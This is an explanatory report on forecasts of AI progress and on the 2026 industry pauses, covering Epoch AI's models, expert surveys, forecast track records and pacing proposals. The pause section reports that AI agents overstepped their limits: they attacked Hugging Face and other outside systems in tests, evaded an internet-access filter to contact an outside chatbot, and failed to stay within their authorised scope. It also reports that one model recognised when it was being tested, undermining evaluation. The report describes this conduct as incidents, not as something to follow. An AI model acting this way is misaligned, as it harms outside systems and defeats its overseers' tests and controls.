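Sevilla and Edelman also expected economic growth to reach about 10% a year by 2035. They estimated that people in the US spend about 30% of their working time on tasks that need no physical presence. One speaker's rule of thumb was that growth rises by one percentage point in a year when AI takes over 1% of all tasks. If AI took over the remote tasks evenly over ten years, growth would rise by three points, to about 5%. Growth of 10% would require AI to automate about 8% of tasks a year, and the remote tasks would run out in less than four years. Epoch's GATE model allows faster growth. In the simplified version discussed earlier, automating 30% of tasks could multiply output by as much as 2.5, which is growth of nearly 10% a year for a decade.

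Robots would then have to take over physical work to keep growth that high. At $100,000 each, $100 billion would buy a million robots and $10 trillion would buy 100 million. The two speakers thought companies could reach 100 million about three years after the first useful robots, or by about 2038. But today's humanoid robots cost between $100,000 and $1 million and do worse work than people. Making 100 million in a year would also take an industry about the size of the world's car industry. If robots can build more robots, growth could accelerate sharply, and both speakers say they can no longer forecast what happens by 2040.

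### What could make progress faster or slower

Sevilla and Edelman name three main uncertainties for the years after 2035: how fast companies can build robots, how much faster science moves with far more researchers, and how much AI gains from becoming smarter than people.

They disagree about most of these. One speaker thought cheap artificial researchers could run huge numbers of experiments in parallel. The speaker first suggested that having a thousand times as many researchers could move some fields ahead by a decade or more in a short time, but under questioning lowered this to perhaps three years for a typical field. The other thought that even a world full of people like the mathematician John von Neumann might progress only twice as fast.

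Manufacturing could also speed up before robots are ready. AI could watch through a phone camera and tell an untrained worker what to do, so factories would need fewer skilled workers. The more sceptical speaker thought this might raise robot production by only about 50%, because the extra workers would still need machines to work with.

The most important way progress could go faster is if algorithms can improve without more compute. In that case, one speaker expects "wild superintelligence" almost as soon as AI can replace AI scientists, much as in *AI 2027*. Even if compute still matters, the speaker thinks the world would look like science fiction within a year of that point.

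Progress would be slower if investors saw too little return to pay for systems ten times larger, or if larger systems stopped producing much better AI. The forecast also leaves out political responses, although both speakers expected job losses to make AI a major political issue. One speaker saw more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up, and put the median perhaps a decade later than the modal forecast, with an even chance of 10% growth only by around 2045. The other speaker thought the gap between the median and modal forecasts was smaller.

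### Why Erdil and Barnett disagreed

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagreed far more in a debate on Epoch AI's podcast in March 2025. Both worked at Epoch at the time and have since left. They thought their views were close to the two extremes among Epoch's staff. They estimated when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

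| Forecast | Who made it | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth above 5% a year | Barnett (median) | 2035–2040 |
| Economic growth above 5% a year | Erdil (median) | about 2060 |
| AI can do any job that people could do remotely | Erdil (median) | about 2055 |
| AI can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | Sevilla and Edelman (modal) | 2034–2035 |
| Economic growth of about 10% a year | Sevilla and Edelman (modal) | 2035 |

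Barnett's median estimate of the time until growth reaches 30% a year was 20 years or slightly longer. He was only 70–80% sure that such growth would follow even if AI matched humans at everything and was cheap to run.

Erdil and Barnett agreed that AI would have its largest economic effects by doing ordinary work. Mathematicians earn a tiny share of all wages, and new technology depends on many things besides mathematics. Erdil therefore didn't think rapid progress in mathematics and programming helped much in predicting when growth would accelerate. He wanted to see progress in agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when circumstances change.

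His example was Claude playing the video game *Pokémon*. The model had been trained on many guides and could explain how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, but it took about 72 hours to find its way out. Barnett had seen similar failures with Operator, OpenAI's tool for using a computer, which kept looping back to the same content. Erdil accepted that models were getting better at such tasks but saw no clear trend to extend into the future.

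He also had a theory about why these abilities would take longer. Many things people find easy are hard for machines, an observation known as Moravec's paradox, and Erdil explained it by looking at how much people differ in ability. Chess programs needed roughly 100,000 times more compute, counting gains from better software, to go from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use, so he concluded that evolution had not optimised people for chess. But almost everyone can handle objects well enough to assemble furniture, which suggests that evolution has refined this skill and that it will be harder for machines to match. Erdil called this a tendency with exceptions.

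Part of the disagreement also came from their earlier forecasts. Before he studied AI, Erdil might have put growth of 30% a year about 200 years away, while Barnett had expected it in the late 21st century. Both had since moved to earlier dates. Barnett asked why Erdil didn't move his earlier still, arguing that someone who expects to keep revising a forecast in the same direction should revise it now. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to conclude that he was biased.

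Barnett's objection looks stronger now. In November 2023, Erdil expected AI to be able to do any remote job in 40 years. By the time of the debate, he had lowered this to 30 years, largely because AI companies' revenue was growing faster than he had predicted. In his essay the following month, he estimated about 20 years. Revenue has since grown faster than the slower path in that essay, too.

The trend in agency is also clearer, at least for software, where METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months. Erdil was right that progress is uneven, since horizons for operating a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. But that gap is only five to seven doublings. If screen work improves at the same pace as software work, it will reach today's software level in about two years. This weakens the case for a 30-year wait for remote work, though it has little bearing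 on physical work.

### When Erdil expected the slowdown

Erdil was also the guest on the Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?* (2025), published on 28 March. Epoch released the debate the same day, as Grilo noted in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025).

In the interview, Erdil called a slowdown at the end of the decade the most plausible outcome. Developers would reach their spending limit on larger clusters by around 2030, before AI produced enough economic value to pay for further rapid growth. He thought the economic feedback loop might become strong about ten years after that, or later. By his account, the general view at Epoch was that this wouldn't happen within five years, though his colleagues disagreed about how much longer it would take.

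OpenAI was then forecasting revenue of $100 billion a year by 2029. Erdil found that impressive for one company but nowhere near enough for a strong feedback loop. So far, he seems right that $100 billion is too little. OpenAI and Anthropic together have passed that amount in yearly revenue, and investors and other businesses still pay for most of the industry's capital spending. But revenue in 2029 could be much larger than OpenAI forecast. Even if the two companies' growth slows as his later essay suggests, they would together earn about $1.2 trillion a year by early 2029.

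Erdil also argued from history that the software feedback loop needs more chips. If AI algorithms had improved 3x a year for the last 35 years, they would now be about 5e16 times more efficient. GATE's default requirement for full automation is about 1e36 FLOP of effective compute. At that rate of improvement, the requirement would have been about 5e52 FLOP with the algorithms of 35 years ago. Erdil considered anything much above 1e40 FLOP implausible, because evolution produced the human brain with roughly that much computation or less.

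So algorithms can't have improved that fast for so long. The fast progress probably began around 2012 to 2015, when developers also began to increase compute rapidly. Erdil took this as a sign that better algorithms depend on compute for experiments. If so, a much larger research workforce wouldn't achieve as much without more chips.

The timing fits his explanation but doesn't rule out others, since many more researchers and much more money entered the field during the same years. The timing also doesn't show how AI researchers would perform if they could learn far more from each experiment.

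Erdil told the Future of Life Institute that clear trends in agency, long-term planning, physical skills and the ability to work with long documents would move his forecast earlier, though not necessarily to before 2030. A breakthrough in robotics would matter a lot. If larger systems brought little improvement for five to ten years, he would consider dates as late as 2100. Soon after the interview, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch to start Mechanize, which Patel describes as a company dedicated to automating all work.

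### What has changed since then

Epoch's forecast that the world's computing capacity would grow 2.3x a year has held up well. Additions of new capacity have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Revenue has grown faster than Sevilla and Edelman expected. One of them thought it could double every year until 2030, because tripling would be hard to sustain. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and October 2026, reaching a level that annual doubling would not have reached until spring 2028.

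Capabilities have improved faster since reasoning models appeared, but Epoch AI warned that this acceleration might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. Those tasks include much of the ordinary work that Erdil and Barnett considered most important for economic growth.

On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra's record on Epoch's capabilities index by five points, a gain that normally takes about four months. Epoch's staff wrote that AI's contributions to AI research could accelerate progress, but called the score "just one data point". The announcement did not change the dates in the 2025 forecasts.

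Sevilla, Edelman and Erdil all assume that algorithms improve quickly only while compute grows quickly, and the METR findings matter more for this assumption. METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of progress without faster growth in training compute. If AI made that possible, slower growth in compute may reduce progress less than the three expected. But Anthropic may have given its researchers many more chips for experiments, and its total supply of chips was still growing fast.

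Sevilla and Edelman wanted people to compare their forecast with reality after two years, in September 2027. They warned that AI would look far more impressive by then even if progress was slower than they expected, so impressive new abilities alone would be a poor reason to switch to a faster forecast.

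## How far apart are the forecasts, and how have earlier ones fared?

Forecasts from outside Epoch AI for when advanced AI will arrive range from 2027 to the end of the century. Many of these forecasters were answering different questions, so the range overstates how much they disagree. But there are still some large disagreements among forecasters who were answering the same question.

### The main forecasts

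The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). In April and May 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

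AI Impacts, a research group, surveys many more people. It emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

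Volunteers on the forecasting site Metaculus expect advanced AI sooner. In July 2026, their combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general system, which also has to pass physical tests such as assembling a model car. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power in the 2030s.

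Some forecasts from autumn 2026 are earlier still. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes a yearly *State of AI Report*, and the last prediction in the October edition is simply "AGI 2027" (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). Also in October, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five.

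Two other studies look ahead to 2030 without predicting AGI. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They conclude that progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate.

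| Forecast | Milestone | Definition and conditions | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI; assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI | No definition | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
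| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AGI | Does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person | 2029–2031 |
| Mertens and colleagues, July 2026 | Most text-based tasks | Succeeds 88–97% of the time at the minimum acceptable quality; assumes recent trends continue | 2030 |
| Hobbs and colleagues, February 2026 | State of AI in 2030 | Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | All four plausible |
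| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Passes harder tests, some of them physical | October 2032 |
| Sevilla and Edelman, September 2025 | All cognitive tasks | Costs no more than a person; most likely path, not a median | 2034–2035 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation; assumes AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
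| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Same as above | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Automation of every occupation | Machines could do all jobs | 2098 |

### How much depends on the question

The wording of a question can change the forecast by decades. The AI Impacts survey puts machines that can do every task at 2042 and the automation of every occupation at 2098, 56 years later. The dates should be close, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes the two by the time companies need to put AI to work, but according to Portfolio, the occupation question was about when AI *could* take over every occupation. AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large, so neither date is a precise guide. Both have been moving earlier, from 2061 in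 2016 for all tasks and from 2164 in 2022 for all occupations.

The term "AGI" is just as ambiguous. Nearly half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI already existed or would within two years, but their definition only required a system to perform a wide range of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the institute's panel must also agree that AGI exists. An AI that outperformed most lawyers and programmers but few managers could count as AGI under the first definition but not the second.

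The institute's 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Without that condition, the median expert's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The institute's date and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 could both be right, because the project's Superhuman AI Researcher has to replace people in only one profession.

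But definitions don't explain most of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone is close to what the institute calls AGI, for which the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The institute's experts answered six months before METR published its findings on Anthropic, and the panel might take a while to agree that AGI exists, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of more than a decade.

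The two groups mainly disagree about how quickly AI would spread from research to everything else. If this spread took only months, it would hardly matter which milestone a forecaster chose. If Tadepalli is right that other professions may need their own data, the milestones could be decades apart. Mowshowitz lists several more milestones that people confuse, such as the first effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

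Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. Experts in forecasting AI gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR later estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace, which makes 8% seem low. But Anthropic is only one company, and the whole field would have to move at three times its 2018–2024 pace to make six years of progress in two.

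People inside AI companies tend to expect more from this feedback loop than academics do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth. Company staff see stronger models first and know how their companies use them, but they also have more reason to believe in what they are building. METR's access to Anthropic narrowed that gap in knowledge for one company.

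### Which forecasts actually include a slowdown

Few of the forecasts in the table give a date for slower progress. Most researchers who do give one base it on limits on compute. Todd expects limits on chip production and power to slow progress after about 2028, Sevilla and Edelman expect a slowdown after 2030, and Erdil expected one at the end of the decade. Ord expected appreciable slowing from 2027.

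A forecast of AGI in 2042 or 2050 doesn't necessarily assume a slowdown. The forecaster might expect AI to keep improving quickly at what it already does well but still lack some other ability. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% thought current methods were enough. Forecasters can't predict when a breakthrough will come by extrapolating growth in chip production.

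Anyone who expects AGI only in 2050 has to give up the assumption either that present trends will continue or that they measure what AGI requires. Even if METR's time horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow from 16 hours at the end of 2026 to more than a billion years by 2050.

Experts' answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about the time horizon imply a slowdown more directly. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that AI completed 80% of the time took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months, but did not expect 8 hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would take nearly three years.

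| Group | 80% horizon expected at the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | about 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | about 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | about 7 years |

The panel may not have meant to predict this, since panelists answered the questions separately and many probably didn't check whether their answers implied a steady trend. By 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon has kept doubling every four months, it passed 8 hours in autumn 2026.

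The idea that progress will stop altogether has little support. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told *The Guardian* that developers could hit a wall they don't foresee, but he considered this unlikely (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*).

### How forecasts of the last two years have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared the median forecasts of superforecasters, experts and the public with 18 months of results. He also checked how often the results fell within his own confidence intervals. Almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while experts did somewhat better.

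| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, on hard programming problems | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
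| Revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue run rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

Of Todd's formal forecasts, three were within his intervals or on track to end within them, and two were much too low. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $150 billion in October. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

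Todd traces many of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. This probably explains many of the other misses too, so the rows of the table are far from independent tests. Todd also chose the measures and graded himself, though he was hard on his own results.

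The Forecasting Research Institute had reached a similar conclusion in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But according to a note on the result, the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, just two more than earlier models had solved between them. The institute's forecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, which strengthens its case.

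Surveyed forecasts for 2025 did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median prediction for each of several benchmarks with the best score at the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

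Forecasters were also about right on two benchmarks for AI research and programming, but all three errors in the table are in the same direction. The choice of forecasters matters as much as the difficulty of the question. These respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the institute's panel, expected 32% a year later.

The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* differently, by how fast events have moved compared with the scenario. Todd cites its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which puts the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. At that pace, an event that the scenario places in December 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. Results varied widely around this average. The largest company's revenue was about 1.7 times what the scenario predicted. AI's help to researchers, the most important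 part of the scenario, was far below the predicted amount in an earlier grading but ahead of it after METR's report. That grade reversed within a year partly because AI improved and partly because nobody had measured its help well before.

### Premature calls in both directions

In summer 2025, many people concluded from the release of GPT-5 alone that AI progress had stalled. OpenAI had promoted the model heavily, and a botched launch disappointed users even though it achieved record benchmark scores. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that this affected the debate in Washington, where David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, declared the pessimists' forecasts wrong, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, considered the idea of imminent AGI practically disproved.

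Over the next 15 months, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 19 points a year, faster than its earlier trend. The people who thought progress had stalled had based that judgment on their experience of using one model.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model then pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding. If the group's latest forecast is right, that change was in the wrong direction. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that events were moving "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027* and that he now expected the milestone around 2030. According to Longterm Wiki, some of the apparent delay arose because major newspapers compared the group's old most likely dates with its new medians, which usually fall later than most likely dates.

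In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reversed much of the change. After new results from METR, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering that requirement removed about 1.6 doublings, which accounts for six to nine months of a total shift of about a year and a half. So up to half of the revision came from a new judgement about how much ability the job requires, which no benchmark measures.

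Predictions about mathematics were the furthest off. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By September 2026, AI appeared to have solved one, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to make new discoveries.

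Company leaders have usually erred the other way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among the five well-known predictions it has settled. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. A reader of Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* objected to its reliance on such people because they need to keep investors interested.

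Todd judges the leaders more generously, and finds that what they expected in six months mostly happened in six to 18 months. He can count a prediction as a little early when a website that marks every missed deadline as a failure counts it as wrong. But if an event takes three times as long as predicted, the forecast was badly wrong about speed, and the leaders' bias would matter a lot for more distant dates. If their two-year forecasts were off by the same factor, events they expect in 2028 could take until 2032.

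The *State of AI Report*'s record also depends on how strictly someone grades it. Benaich marked his ten predictions for the past year as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. He counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them came true, so he can't claim success for the easiest part alone. Lee points out that nobody can apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it has no definition. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll would already call that prediction correct.

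### Why fast progress so far doesn't refute a later slowdown

Someone who expects a slowdown in 2029 and someone who expects none can make the same forecast for 2026. Suppose both expect the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise 15 points a year through 2028, after which the first expects the rate to halve and the second expects it to stay the same. Their forecasts match until 2029 and differ by only 15 points at the end of 2030. If the index had instead risen 20 points a year up to 2026, both forecasts for 2026 would have been too low by the same amount.

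Todd was too cautious about what AI would do by 2026, but he also argued that the main sources of progress would last through 2028, and so far they have. His reasons for expecting a slowdown after 2028 concern chip factories, power stations and the supply of researchers, and better mathematics scores don't add to any of these.

In a Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, according to an older analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If that pattern still holds, people who correct their capability forecasts upwards shouldn't automatically do the same for compute. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects the world's largest data centres to have 92 GW of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 GW in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. This forecast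 will test the pattern more directly, though the total includes data centres that do little AI work.

Fast progress counts indirectly against a slowdown. It has brought in more revenue to pay for chips, and it has given stronger models more time to become useful in AI research before compute growth slows. It also counts heavily against people who predicted that progress would have slowed by now.

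How much recent progress should change a forecast depends on how likely that progress was with and without a coming slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gave a 60% chance to a slowdown by 2030, and thinks the progress since early 2025 was 1.5 times as likely if AI research is speeding itself up enough to prevent a slowdown as if it isn't. Their estimate should fall to 50%.

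## Could developers or governments slow AI progress sooner?

Developers could choose to slow AI progress, or governments could force them to, before a shortage of chips, power or money slows it. Most forecasts leave this possibility out. Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, say they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In forecasts that extend a trend, the same assumption is usually unstated.

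Forecasters can't use past data to predict when politicians or executives will decide to act. They also have good reason to doubt that companies will slow down by themselves. Rodriguez points out in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that when a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Even if every company thought a slowdown would make AI safer, none would want to go first. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

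Forecasts that leave out a deliberate slowdown make early dates look more likely than they are, because people are most likely to slow AI down when it is improving fastest. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody intervenes. If there is a 40% chance that such fast progress would lead companies or governments to delay the milestone past 2027, its actual chance of arriving that year is 36%. If 2027 passes without it, observers may struggle to tell whether the forecast was bad or a slowdown succeeded.

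### What the companies paused in 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes two pauses that followed. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers had told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised that it was being tested about half the time.

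Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. The company paused some of its training environments for several weeks to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its agents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime.

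Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited these pauses to an open letter from late July. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* says that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed the letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but the incidents better explain when they paused and what they paused, since they mostly stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong.

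OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause covered all other training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it is unclear whether training has resumed. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

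On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by then. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. These latest steps are not a response to a particular incident.

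These measures have not visibly slowed AI progress. METR's study of Anthropic found the company improving its models twice as fast as before. The study covered mid-August to late October, which overlapped with the end of the summer pauses. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The pauses were probably too short to have a visible effect anyway. At 15 points a year, a complete stop reduces the gain by about 0.6 points over two weeks and 1.7 over six, which is less than the difference one unusually good model can make. The pauses were also partial. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that initial training would take only 7% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024. Delaying initial training leaves most of a company's chips free for other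 work, and any effect would appear only when the delayed model comes out.

Outsiders can't check the six-week delay either, because only Anthropic knew the original date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay.

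### Amodei's call for pacing

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a broader slowdown. One reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet.

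He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. His plan has three steps:

- Companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately.
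- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown within hours, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk's support was limited because he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

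President Trump rejected the idea. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins." China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Trump and six technology companies did sign an accord on internal controls and outside auditors in late September, but it is voluntary and does not limit the pace of progress.

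Critics also questioned the motives behind the call. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. The investment company Invesco thought any pause might last only weeks, because Trump wanted the United States to lead and Chinese commentators dismissed the safety concerns. It also saw no change in Anthropic's plans to spend nearly $520 billion on infrastructure. A company that keeps buying chips at that rate can return to full speed whenever it likes, unlike one that has lost its investors' confidence.

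In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposes federal legislation. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," but he wants the law to make companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. He also wants capability thresholds that block training or deployment when safety hasn't kept up. Such thresholds depend on good measurements, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

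Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI is six generations from escaping human control, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because this calculation assumes that research stops completely during each wait, when in practice researchers can keep using the previous model. If models improve by 15 index points a year, a 90-day wait would leave researchers with a model only about four points weaker than the new one.

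A longer wait would matter more if AI began to build its successors very quickly. If each model helped to build the next, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however fast its AI researchers worked. The rule would therefore barely slow progress at today's pace, but it could prevent much faster progress.

### Moving compute away from research

Limits on compute would be easier to measure than limits on capability. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggested moving resources from automated AI research to running existing models and building applications if that research became too dangerous. Later, on 18 November, Larsen and Dean (2026) published a more detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the AI Futures Project's blog.

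They propose that each company log everything it runs on its chips, sort the work by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Experiments, training, data generation and the AI agents that help with them would all count as capabilities research. So would safety research that also makes models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research. If it cut the capabilities share to about 20%, it could use 51% for customers and 11% for other research.

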